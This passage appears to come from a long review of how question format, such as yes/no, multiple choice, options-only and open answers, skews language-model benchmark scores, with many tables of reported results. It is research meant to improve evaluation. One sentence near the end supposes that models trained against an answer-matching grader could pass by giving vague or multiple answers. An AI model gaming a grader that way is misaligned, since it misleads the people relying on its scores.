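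| Model | Overall accuracy | Follows, plain | Follows, negated | Does not follow, plain | Does not follow, negated | Floor | Floor, plain questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.8 | 97.7 | 76.1 | 98.0 | 37.2 | 0.675 | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.6 | 89.2 | 76.2 | 87.0 | 24.8 | 0.570 | 0.870 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.1 | 99.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 | 49.1 | 0.642 | 0.648 |
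| GPT-5.4-mini | 65.6 | 67.1 | 71.0 | 88.7 | 23.9 | 0.455 | 0.671 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 60.7 | 40.6 | 86.3 | 90.9 | 16.9 | 0.287 | 0.406 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.8 | 99.7 | 16.0 | 3.0 | 87.8 | 0.095 | 0.030 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.3 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 50.4 | 54.4 | 0.469 | 0.445 |

Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen 3 model, scored 54.8% by almost always answering yes. Averaged over the two cells for each correct answer, its accuracy was 94% when the correct answer was yes and 9.5% when it was no, which gives the floor of 0.095. Llama 3.1 8B had lower accuracy but almost no bias, because it was close to chance in every cell.

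Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5. Hasan and colleagues describe this as few models exceeding random chance, but a bias toward one answer alone can also produce a low floor. Balanced accuracy, calculated from the four cells, was above 0.5 for 23 of the models, though by less than two points for five of them. Most of the models therefore had some ability to tell the two keys apart, but often very little.

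### Testing the key

In its questions about conclusions that do not follow, the benchmark treats an unsupported conclusion as a false one. The premise "Savir might be at the party" does not establish whether he will probably be there. A careful reader asked "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" could object that the premise leaves the matter open, but the benchmark accepts only yes.

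The plain question has a milder form of the same problem. "No" can mean that the statement is false or that the premise does not establish it. A model that answers no to both "Is it true...?" and "Is it false...?" may be using no to mean "not established". It then gets a point for one answer and loses a point for the other.

The stronger models' results fit this explanation. When the conclusion did not follow, Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 87.0% of the plain questions and only 24.8% of the negated ones. Overall it appears to lean towards no, with a bias of −0.25, but on the plain questions alone, its accuracy differs by only about two points between questions whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no.

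One of the five wordings in the benchmark avoids the dispute by asking about the inference itself, as in "Is it valid to conclude that...?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that...?". Gemma 4 31B scored 100% with this wording, after rounding, but 85% with "true" and "false" and 87% with "correct" and "incorrect". Negated questions about conclusions that do not follow make up about 13% of each set, so a model that missed only those would score about 87%. However, the disputed answer keys cannot explain every model's errors. GPT-oss 120B scored 85% with "true" and "false" but 63% with "valid" and "invalid".

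Negation with the word "not" adds another ambiguity. Readers can take "Is it not correct that Savir will be there?" as asking whether the statement is incorrect or as inviting agreement, like "It's correct, isn't it?", and the two readings have opposite answers. Hasan and colleagues found that average accuracy was 52.3% on questions that used "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% on otherwise identical questions that used "not correct" or "not valid".

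Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and its share of yes answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. The model usually gave the opposite answer to the key, so it would have scored 82.5% if the key had followed the other reading. The drop is strong evidence that wording changes the answers, but weak evidence that Sonnet cannot handle negation.

Hasan and colleagues excluded these "not" questions from the main scores but included "Does it not follow that...?", which has the same ambiguity. Average accuracy on that wording was 29.2%, compared with 49% to 58% for the other negated wordings.

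The plain questions therefore give a cleaner test. On these, ten of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5, about as many as before, and the most biased models still did worst. But several strong models had much higher floors than before, such as 0.977 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.870 for Claude Opus 4.7. There is good evidence that many of the small models have a severe response bias. For the strongest models, much of the apparent failure depends on negated questions with debatable answer keys.

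The results also cover only direct answers. Hasan and colleagues turned reasoning off where possible, set the GPT-oss models to their lowest reasoning level, and read the first token of the answer. DeepSeek-R1 7B gave neither yes nor no on 61.5% of the prompts, and they counted these responses as wrong, so its floor of 0.001 reflects missing answers as well as bias.

A model that really does fail on negated statements may still have the information it needs to judge them. Laubrock trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true. The probes were almost always right, even for several models that answered negated statements poorly. Those were base models, and further training largely fixed their answers.

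### Do models lean towards no?

People who answer opinion surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do the same. He asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, 7,595 questions about legal texts, in English, German and Polish. Each question had five wordings. The neutral one offered two named options, such as "Valid" or "Void". The other four were a plain yes/no question ("Is this clause valid?") and questions beginning "Do you agree...?", "Don't you agree...?" and "Do you disagree...?".

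In English, the models gave the answer that rejects the description ("Void" in this example) more often when the question was yes/no. For GPT-4o, such answers rose from 1,265 to 2,145 out of 3,394. The increase ranged from 31% to 203% across the five models. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

Braun's results look more like a reluctance to accept the description than a preference for the word "no". All five models rejected the description more often under every yes/no wording than under the neutral one. Braun concludes instead that the models prefer "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement, but the published counts for "Do you disagree...?" do not support this well. Answering "no" to that question means that the description fits. GPT-4o chose the fitting option 2,129 times under the neutral wording, so consistent answers would have produced 2,129 noes, but it gave only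 1,476. Braun reports this as a 17% increase in "no" because he compares it with the 1,265 neutral answers that meant the opposite.

The neutral wording may have had a bias of its own, because it always named the fitting option first. In one task, Llama-3.1-8B had to say whether a contract clause capped a party's liability. Half of the clauses did, but under the neutral wording the model answered "Cap" for 1,241 of 1,246 and scored 50%. With the plain yes/no question, it leaned towards no instead, and was right on 66% of the clauses with a cap and 93% of those without. This shift raised its overall accuracy to 80%.

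Braun used only legal texts and one prompt for each wording. *RBCorr* (2026), which proposes a correction for response bias, gives some support from other data. It found a moderate lean towards no on yes/no datasets in all the models it tested. The lean was usually smaller in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

Other evidence shows no common direction. Of the 29 models that Hasan and colleagues tested, 15 leaned towards yes and 14 towards no, although the debatable answer keys exaggerate some of the leanings towards no. The leanings also varied with the inference being tested. On the easiest, from "probably" to "might", 28 models leaned towards yes, but on two of the hardest, the models split almost evenly.

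### Why the direction varies

Training is one likely reason models lean toward yes or no. Dong and colleagues compared two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, which are the same size but were trained differently. On questions about whether a tool would help in a physical situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, one release said yes too rarely and the other too often. In several model families, larger models had a criterion (the measure of this lean) closer to neutral, but size did not predict the criterion across all families together.

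A model may lean towards no because it needs a lot of evidence before it recommends an action, or because it favours the word "no". Dong and colleagues separated these causes by also asking reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where no means that the tool is a good idea. A cautious model should say yes more often to these questions, while a model that favours the word should still say no. In four of the 16 models, the lean came almost entirely from a preference for "no". The other 12 were still too cautious after the researchers removed that preference from the estimate. Jev, the commercial decision model, was also too cautious, even though it returns a probability and has no answer word to prefer.

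A model's preference for yes or no on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its preference on another. Dong and colleagues found almost no correlation between the criterion on their own questions and that on three of four other benchmarks. A correction estimated on one benchmark may therefore distort accuracy further on the next.

### Models that answer questions about images

Developers of models that take images and text have long worried about a bias towards yes, because it makes a model report things that are not in the image. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, measured this bias in LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open model from 2023 that researchers still use for such studies. The benchmarks pair two almost identical questions or images so that the correct answer is yes for one and no for the other. Paired accuracy counts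 a pair as correct only if the model gets both right.

| Benchmark | Keys that are yes | Answers that are yes | Accuracy | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 50.0% | 95.4% | 53.4% | 7.4% |
| SugarCrepe | 50.0% | 92.0% | 57.5% | 15.2% |
| NaturalBench | 50.0% | 85.7% | 60.2% | 21.6% |
| HallusionBench | 42.2% | 89.8% | 45.6% | 9.8% |

When the correct answer is yes for half the questions, the overall accuracy and the share of questions the model answers yes determine its accuracy on each kind of question. On Winoground, which asks whether a caption matches a picture when another caption uses the same words in a different order, the model was right on about 99% of the questions whose correct answer is yes and 8% of those whose correct answer is no. Paired accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy on the no questions, because every correct pair includes a correct no, and here it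 comes close to that limit.

The same model instead favoured no on MME, a benchmark that includes recognising landmarks, films and artworks. It answered yes 42.3% of the time, although yes was the correct answer to half the questions. Chan and colleagues suggest that the bias towards yes appears mainly when a question depends on fine detail.

Whether a model appears to prefer yes or no can even depend on who runs the test. POPE asks whether an object is in a photograph, and the correct answer to half of its questions is yes. In its hardest set, the absent objects are ones that often appear in similar scenes. Chan and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 7B said yes to 57.9% of the questions in this set, while *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) reports 45.2% for a compressed copy of the model. Differences in compression, prompts or software could all contribute to such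 a gap.

The readout, the method used to extract an answer from the model's output, can create a large bias by itself. Jayakumar and Thilak found that the model always began its answer with a capitalized "Yes" or "No" preceded by a space. These are different tokens from plain "yes" and "no". One readout compared only the probabilities of the lower-case tokens, which the model never produced in 9,000 answers. On the hardest set, it counted 924 of the model's 1,644 noes as yes. This raised the apparent share of yes answers from 45.2% to 76.0% and lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 69.9%, although the model's written answers were unchanged. They could not establish whether any published result used this readout.

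A method that reduces false alarms may improve the model's sensitivity, shift its bias toward no, or both. *CAST* (2026) presents a method that steers the model's attention to the image and reports that it substantially reduces the "yes-bias" of LLaVA-1.5 7B. The paper gives the full counts for two POPE sets, one where the absent objects are common and one where they are chosen at random. Applying the formulas for d′ and c to those counts gives the following values.

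| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects, before | 90.7% | 18.3% | 86.2% | 2.23 | −0.21 |
| Common objects, after | 85.1% | 8.0% | 88.6% | 2.45 | +0.18 |
| Random objects, before | 89.3% | 13.1% | 88.1% | 2.36 | −0.06 |
| Random objects, after | 86.0% | 5.5% | 90.2% | 2.68 | +0.26 |

The method made the model better at telling present objects from absent ones, but it also moved the criterion past neutral, turning a mild lean towards yes into a mild lean towards no. It also introduced a bias on the random objects, where the model previously had almost none.

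According to a common explanation, repeated in *CAST*, these models lean towards yes because developers train them mostly on examples with positive answers. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) shows that further training can change this lean. It trained LLaVA-1.5 7B to tell similar descriptions apart. On 444 of the hardest POPE questions, the first version of the training raised the share of yes answers from 43.0% to 86.3% and lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 61.0%. A corrected version raised the share to 61.7% and lowered accuracy by 4.8 points. Training only on the answers, without the added objectives, also produced a lean towards yes, with yes making up 58.8% of answers.

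### Models that reason first

Models can still favor yes or no when they write out their reasoning before answering. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gave models pairs of comparison questions, such as whether one quantity is larger than another and the same question with the quantities swapped. The correct answer was yes for half of the questions, but the share of yes answers from Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini depended on the subject and on whether the question asked for the larger or the smaller quantity.

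The study counted the pairs on which a model systematically gave the same answer to both questions, although only one of the two answers could be right. The table also shows the results when the models could answer "N/A".

| Model | Contradictory pairs, yes or no only | Contradictory pairs, "N/A" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5% | 12.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.4% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 1.0% |
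| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The problem was small for most of these models. Allowing "N/A" helped some of them but hardly changed how often GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself, so being forced to choose does not explain most of its contradictions.

Newer models still show response biases on questions about values. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models at different reasoning levels. Huang asked whether they approved or opposed an action, reversed the printed order of yes and no, and replaced the words with neutral labels. On a scale from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.70 towards the word "no". GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had almost no preference for either word, but had a bias of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, whatever label stood for it.

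Asking for reasoning changed these biases but did not reliably remove them. GPT-5.6 Luna remained biased towards the affirmative verdict at every reasoning level, while Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its highest level. Huang's questions are moral dilemmas with no answer key, so they can reveal a bias but cannot show how much it would lower a score on a benchmark with correct answers.

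## How answer options raise or lower scores compared with open questions

The content of the options affects a score, as does their order. Options can help a model correctly answer a question it could not have answered without them. Wrong options can also draw a model away from an answer it would otherwise have given.

### How options help

One MMLU question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. Without answer options, a model has to produce the number 76. With the options 75, 76, 22 and 23, a model that can't count the list correctly may still choose the right answer. It can rule out 22 and 23 because the list is clearly longer, then guess between 75 and 76. If it miscounts and gets 77, it can pick the nearest option, or count again because 77 isn't an option.

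Options also let a model work backwards. Suppose the task is to find the whole number x that satisfies x³ + x = 130, and the options are 4, 5, 6 and 7. The model can substitute each option, get 68, 130, 222 and 350, and choose 5 without solving the equation.

Some answer options contain clues that let a model guess the answer without seeing the question. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives the example of a question whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or because the other three do not degrade, which suggests that the question is about recycling.

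### Answering without the question

Evaluators can look for such clues by showing the model only the options, without the question. The resulting score, called options-only accuracy, should be close to the chance baseline if the options contain no clues and the model doesn't gain from a preference for certain answer letters.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. They tested it on questions it had not seen in training. The last column below shows how much of the distance from chance to 100% each score covers.

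| Benchmark | Chance | Options-only accuracy | Share of the way to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 50% | 83% | 66% |

MMLU-Pro has more options than MMLU and is a harder test, but its options revealed more about which answer was correct. Chandak and colleagues point out that GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options, and they suspect that options written by language models are easier to tell apart from correct ones.

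TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, shows how hard such clues are to remove. In its original multiple-choice version, several wrong options often restated the same misconception, so the correct answer was the odd one out. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown note in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) that a decision tree, which applies a short series of simple rules, could score almost 80% without reading the question. The official revision has one correct and one wrong option, so neither can be the odd one out. The 83% in the table is for this revised version, so its true and false answers must still differ in other ways.

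A similar repair failed on HellaSwag, which tests whether models can choose the most sensible continuation of a text. Other researchers had selected a cleaner subset, GoldenSwag, on which models prompted with only the options did worse than on the full HellaSwag. But when Chandak and colleagues measured options-only accuracy after training, it was 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

These scores show that the clues exist, but not how much an ordinary model relies on them. Qwen3-4B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone with the special training, but only 23% without it. A model that can also see the question may be able to answer without the clues.

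### Clues that survive shuffling

Shuffling the options removes the advantage of a preferred letter, but not clues in the options' content. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* shows this with 11,990 four-option questions from an official exam for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to answer each question from its options alone, shown in eight random orders. The study discarded every question that Haiku got right at least five of the eight times, which left 8,128.

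Other models then answered the remaining questions from the options alone. To separate clues from letter preferences, the study calculated the score that each model's distribution of letters would earn by itself. If q(r) is the share of the model's answers on letter r and g(r) is the share of correct answers there, then

score expected from letters = q(A) × g(A) + q(B) × g(B) + q(C) × g(C) + q(D) × g(D).

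| Model | Options-only accuracy | Expected from letters | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.7% | 24.2% | +1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B scored above chance because it answered A 92% of the time and A was correct slightly more often than the other letters. GPT-5.6 picked the four letters about equally often and still got half of the questions right. After filtering with Haiku, the questions appeared free of clues when tested on Haiku, but they still contained many that stronger models could use.

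For 400 of the questions, the study also placed the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn. A model that ignored the content of the options would average 25% across the four positions, however strongly it favored one letter. Its accuracy at each position would equal the rate at which it picked that letter, and the four rates sum to 100%. Sonnet 4.6 strongly favored the last option, scoring 12.2% with the correct answer at A and 65.0% with it at D. But it averaged 35.7%, and GPT-5.6 averaged 50.2%, so both were using the content.

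Knowledge of the law may help identify correct options without the question. For example, one question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to perform "minor" everyday transactions, and a wrong one changes "minor" to "various". Someone who knows the civil code could recognise the correct wording. Copying from statutes does not explain the results, because searching Ukrainian legislation for each option's opening words identified the correct answer only 12.8% of the time.

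Memorisation of the published exam could also explain the result. To test this, the study hid one wrong option and asked the models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases, so it had probably seen some of the questions. However, when given only the options, it did no better on those questions than on the others.

Replacing the wrong options with correct answers to other questions did not solve the problem either. Sonnet's options-only accuracy in the study fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, far enough below the 25% expected from guessing to show that the options still carry information about the answer.

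The same test found no clues to the answer in the options of LEXam's four-option questions. These options, such as "i and iii", refer to statements in the question, so they mean nothing without it. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% when shown only the options. With the question included, they scored 80.8% and 64.2%, respectively.

### Reasoning before or after seeing the options

Options-only tests don't measure how much a model gains from reading the question and the options together. Raman and colleagues measured this by comparing five formats, using 27 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o3, and 15 benchmarks, including MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and several sets of mathematics problems.

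| Format | What the model sees while it reasons | How it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | The options | Picks an option |
| Standard | The question and the options | Picks an option |
| Open | The question | Writes its own answer |
| Reasoning first | The question; the options appear afterwards | Picks a letter without further reasoning |
| None of the above | As in the formats with options, with one option replaced | Picks an option |

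Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher in the standard format than in the open one, and Raman and colleagues report even larger gains for reasoning models. However, a high score on the open questions limits the possible gain. For example, o3 got 77.3% of them right, so it could gain at most 22.7 points.

Some gain is expected from guessing alone. Let A_FT be a model's accuracy on the open questions and A_MC its accuracy on the same questions with k options. By the guessing model, options that helped only through lucky guesses would give an accuracy of

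A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k.

Raman and colleagues' measure of exploitation, E, is the accuracy beyond this amount. They write it as

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k.

Suppose a model scores 80% with four options and 60% without them. Then E = (0.80 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. Guessing on the 40% of questions the model missed without options would account for 10 points of the 20-point raw gap, and E is the other 10.

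E depends on how much room the model has to improve. It cannot exceed (1 − A_FT)(k − 1)/k, which is about 17 points for o3 with four options, so a low E for a strong model may mean only that it had few missed questions to recover. Raman and colleagues found the largest values of E mostly among reasoning models with fewer than 32 billion parameters.

E also rises when the grader rejects a correct open answer, because this lowers A_FT. Raman and colleagues graded open answers with a program that checks whether two numbers or formulas are equivalent. They removed questions whose reference answers the program could not handle, but it could still reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, so some of the 30 to 40 points may come from grading errors.

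For reasoning models, picking the option nearest to their open answer explains only a small part of the gain from seeing options. When a reasoning model got a question wrong in open form but right with options, the correct option was closest to its open answer in about 23% of cases. The share was over 80% for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

This habit also makes wrong answers hard to interpret. Test writers often design a wrong option to reveal a particular mistake, like the 75 in the counting question. But a model might reach 74 by some other error and then pick 75 because it is the closest option. The summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, in the version accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, notes that a model's wrong choice often misrepresents its actual mistake.

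Multiple choice remained a good proxy for performance on open questions when models reasoned only before they saw the options. The models had to work out an answer and then match it to a letter, so they couldn't test the options one by one. Some models reached the right answer but picked the wrong letter, so Raman and colleagues counted a question as correct if either the open answer or the letter was right. Even with this allowance, and after a correction for clues in the options alone, all but one of the models tested did better when they could reason with the options in view.

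That finding does not cover most reasoning models, which cannot answer with a single letter without reasoning again. Qwen3 is an exception, because users can turn off its reasoning for the second step. The other reasoning models could reconsider their answers after seeing the options, so the format no longer separated solving the question from using the options.

### Does reasoning make models better at using clues?

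In Raman and colleagues' options-only test, every reasoning model outscored every model without built-in reasoning. Qwen3-32B scored highest, at 13 points above random guessing. MMLU-Pro, which has harder wrong options, gave most models less help through its options than MMLU did, but reasoning models still gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than the other models gained from MMLU's.

Reasoning models also tend to be newer and differently trained, so comparing them with other models does not show that reasoning itself caused their advantage. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the effect of reasoning in 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Reasoning improved accuracy in 27 of them when the model was given the question, but in only 15 when it was given just the options.

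The legal study found the same pattern in a single model. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 73.8% to 80.5% when it was given the question. When it was given only the options, accuracy rose from 34.3% to 38.8%, which could be due to chance. Reasoning seems to help models mainly when they have the question, and some of the difference between models in options-only accuracy probably comes from differences in knowledge.

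### When options lower the score

Options can also make a question harder. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from three medical benchmarks as open questions and tested 11 models on both versions. The next table shows results for eight of them. The last column gives E, calculated from the two accuracies and rounded to whole points.

| Model | Open questions | Standard multiple choice | E, in points |
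|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8% | 90.6% | +1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.6% | 88.9% | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.3% | 87.1% | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.9% | 82.4% | −3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 73.1% | 64.2% | −16 |
| Llama-3-8B | 70.6% | 65.6% | −12 |
| MedGemma-4B | 69.9% | 64.6% | −13 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.5% | 55.6% | −20 |

The options raised the large models' scores only about as much as random guessing would have on the questions they missed without them. The small models scored lower with the options, even though guessing alone should have raised their scores. Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that the wrong options interfere with the small models' reasoning. A preference for certain letters is not the main cause, since Gemma-3-4B scored 53.5% when the options had no labels.

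The grading was more lenient than in Raman and colleagues' study, which may explain part of the contrast. A language model matched each open answer to one of the original options, and a second model checked answers that had no clear match. People agreed with the first model on 95.5% of 300 sampled answers. A medical expert judged about 12% of the second model's decisions to be wrong, but that model handled at most about a tenth of the answers. If these rates apply to every model tested, grading errors could account for up to about 6 points, enough to explain all of the 5-point gaps for Llama-3-8B and MedGemma-4B but not all of the 12-point gap for Gemma-3-4B.

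### Removing the correct option

Replacing an option with "none of the above" tests whether a model can reject all the others. Raman and colleagues worded it "No other option is correct" because they shuffled the options. With k options, they replaced the correct answer in one out of k questions and a random wrong answer in the rest, so a program that always picked the new option would score no better than chance.

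When the question was hidden, the change reduced the reasoning models' lead over the other models from 12.6 to 5.3 points. Reasoning models chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, although it was correct only 25% of the time. Their written reasoning often seems to treat the item as a possible trick question.

Most of the models lost between 2 and 15 points when they had the question and had already reasoned about it. The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model picked "none of the above" in 58% of the cases where it was correct and 6% of the cases where it was not. Its main error was therefore accepting a wrong option when the right one was missing, rather than picking the new option too readily.

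Cocchieri and colleagues replaced the correct answer in every question with "none", and accuracy fell much further. GPT-5-mini dropped from 90.6% to 64.1%, Llama-3.3-70B from 82.4% to 42.0%, and MedGemma-4B from 64.6% to 5.9%. A high score on this test could reflect either good judgement or a general tendency to pick "none", because a program that always picked "none" would score 100%.

The replacement can also make the answer debatable. If a question asks for the most likely diagnosis and the best option has been removed, a reader may reasonably pick the most likely remaining option. A drop in accuracy then partly reflects how the model interprets the instructions.

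### Differences between formats in art history

*EduArt* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, 2026) reports some of the largest gaps between formats. It tested 12 models on 871 art history questions written for school students, in seven formats including multiple choice, true/false, filling in blanks and finding wrong words in a text. The average below gives each format equal weight.

| Model | Single-answer multiple choice | Average over seven formats |
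|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.5% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.7% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.1% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.6% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.3% | 64.8% |

Opus 4.6 scored 23.9% when it had to fill in blanks without a list of words, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 6.2% at finding wrong words. For 10 of the 12 models, scores on the best and worst formats differed by more than 50 points.

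Spinaci and colleagues conclude that knowing art history and applying it in different tasks are separate abilities. The score gaps between formats are weaker evidence for this than their size suggests. Each format had its own questions, so some formats may have had harder ones. All the questions outside multiple choice were in Italian, while more than half of the single-answer multiple-choice questions were in English. The program that graded open blanks compared spelling, so it could reject a valid synonym.

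Spinaci and colleagues also found that blanks with a list of words to choose from were harder than blanks without one, after adjusting for the model, the language and the presence of an image, so recognising an answer was not always easier than producing one. Asking for a short justification changed accuracy on blanks with a word list by between −35 and +41 points, depending on the model. These large changes suggest that the models sometimes had trouble with the required form of the answer rather than with art history.

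### One option at a time

An evaluator can prevent a model from comparing options by splitting a multiple-choice question into several true/false questions. The model sees one option at a time and has to accept the correct one and reject all the others. Zhou and colleagues used this conversion as one of three ways to test the same knowledge in another form. They found that accuracy on individual questions was not robust, particularly in models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

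Converting a multiple-choice question into a separate yes/no judgement on each option makes it harder to get the whole question right by guessing. With four options, random answers get all four judgements right only 1 time in 16. A model that judged each option correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get 66% of the questions fully right. A preference for yes or no also affects the results, because a model that accepts every option will judge the correct one rightly and all the others wrongly.

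Some multiple-choice questions don't work when the model has to judge each option separately. If a question asks for the best treatment, a wrong option may describe a treatment that works but is not the best, and a model that sees only that option has nothing to compare it with.

### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options. In their method, answer matching, the model under test sees only the question and writes its own answer. A second model then judges whether that answer matches the correct one, without having to solve the question.

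They first tested this on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions whose open answers a program can check reliably. The table shows how well each method agreed with the program about which questions Qwen2.5-7B got right. Scott's π corrects for chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
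| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the correct answer | 0.72 |
| One option at a time, true or false | 0.43 |
| Standard multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Most probable option, with the options hidden from the model | 0.07 |

Even a very small model was good at matching answers to the correct one, while a much larger model made more errors when it had to judge answers without seeing the correct one. When the model's results on standard multiple-choice questions differed with and without the options, it was right with them and wrong without them 85% of the time.

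The true/false method gave an overall accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but often marked different questions as correct. The comparison somewhat favours answer matching, because the matching model and the program graded the same response. The methods that used options required a new response, and two attempts at a question can differ for reasons unrelated to the options.

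Chandak and colleagues then had people grade 800 answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. When recent models graded answers by matching them to a reference answer, they agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. On the GPQA Diamond questions that were suitable for open answers, accuracy fell by more than 20 points across the models tested when the options were removed, and the best model scored about 60%. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up in the rankings, while some open models moved down.

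In tests of 17 models, answer matching, in which a second model checks each free-form answer against a reference, cost no more than multiple choice. Models wrote longer responses when they had options, often because they solved the question first, found that their answer was not listed and tried again. The shorter responses without options saved enough to offset the cost of the second model.

### Questions that cannot be opened up

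Many multiple-choice questions cannot be used without their options. "Which of the following is a mammal?", for example, would have thousands of correct answers. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that had a single answer and were specific enough to answer without options. This removed more than half of the questions and left a larger share of science and mathematics. A score on open versions of the remaining questions is therefore not comparable with a published score on the full benchmark.

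Rewording questions can make more of them usable without answer options. Cocchieri and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reword the final sentence of each MedQA question and kept 1,259 of the 1,273. Many of these questions describe a patient in detail and ask for a diagnosis or treatment, so they are probably easier to convert than short questions that depend on the list of options.

A matching model can make mistakes, especially if developers train their models to score well with it. A model might pass by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest publishing multiple-choice scores alongside answer-matching scores, so that a model that does well only with answer matching would raise suspicion.

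### Flawed test or different skill?

Whether a gap between formats is a problem depends on what people use the score for. Raman and colleagues cite an analysis of ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2% of the tasks resembled multiple choice. If an evaluator uses a multiple-choice score to predict how well a model will answer users' open questions, any points that come from the options make the prediction too optimistic.

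Eliminating wrong options and checking answers are real skills. A doctor may rule out diagnoses from a list, and an engineer may test several designs without being able to invent a better one. If a model needs both the question and its knowledge of the subject to reject the wrong options, a higher score on multiple-choice questions than on open ones shows that it is better at recognising answers than at producing them. The multiple-choice score is then a valid measure of recognition, but it would be a mistake to report it as a measure of the ability to produce answers.

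Shallow clues are a flaw for either purpose. If a soda can is the only drink among the options, that clue helps on the test but would not help someone choose between real alternatives. Cases where a model uses knowledge to work out the hidden question, or to recognise a correct statement of the law, are harder to judge. *BenchMarker* treats working out the question as less of a problem, since the model then effectively answers it. Recognising a true statement is weaker evidence, because it does not show that the model can pick the true statement that answers the question.

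We cannot tell these cases apart from the size of the gap. Suppose that on each of two tests, a model scores 80% with four options and 60% without them, so E is 10 points on both. If its options-only accuracy is 25% on the first test and 45% on the second, clues in the options alone cannot explain the gap on the first test but could explain much of it on the second.

Some systems, such as decision models, only have to choose among given options, so their accuracy on open questions would be a poor measure of how well they choose.

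## Forced-choice tests of values, where no answer is correct

Researchers also use the forced-choice format to study models' political opinions, moral views and cultural values. These tests have no correct answers, so the evaluator measures how often a model picks options that express a certain view and treats that share as a trait of the model. For example, *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) tests 20 models on 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible options. In half of the scenarios, one option favours obedience and the other favours values such as autonomy and equality, which the paper calls emancipative. A model that picks the emancipative option in 70% of those scenarios scores 70% on that trait.

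### Why changed answers are easy to miss

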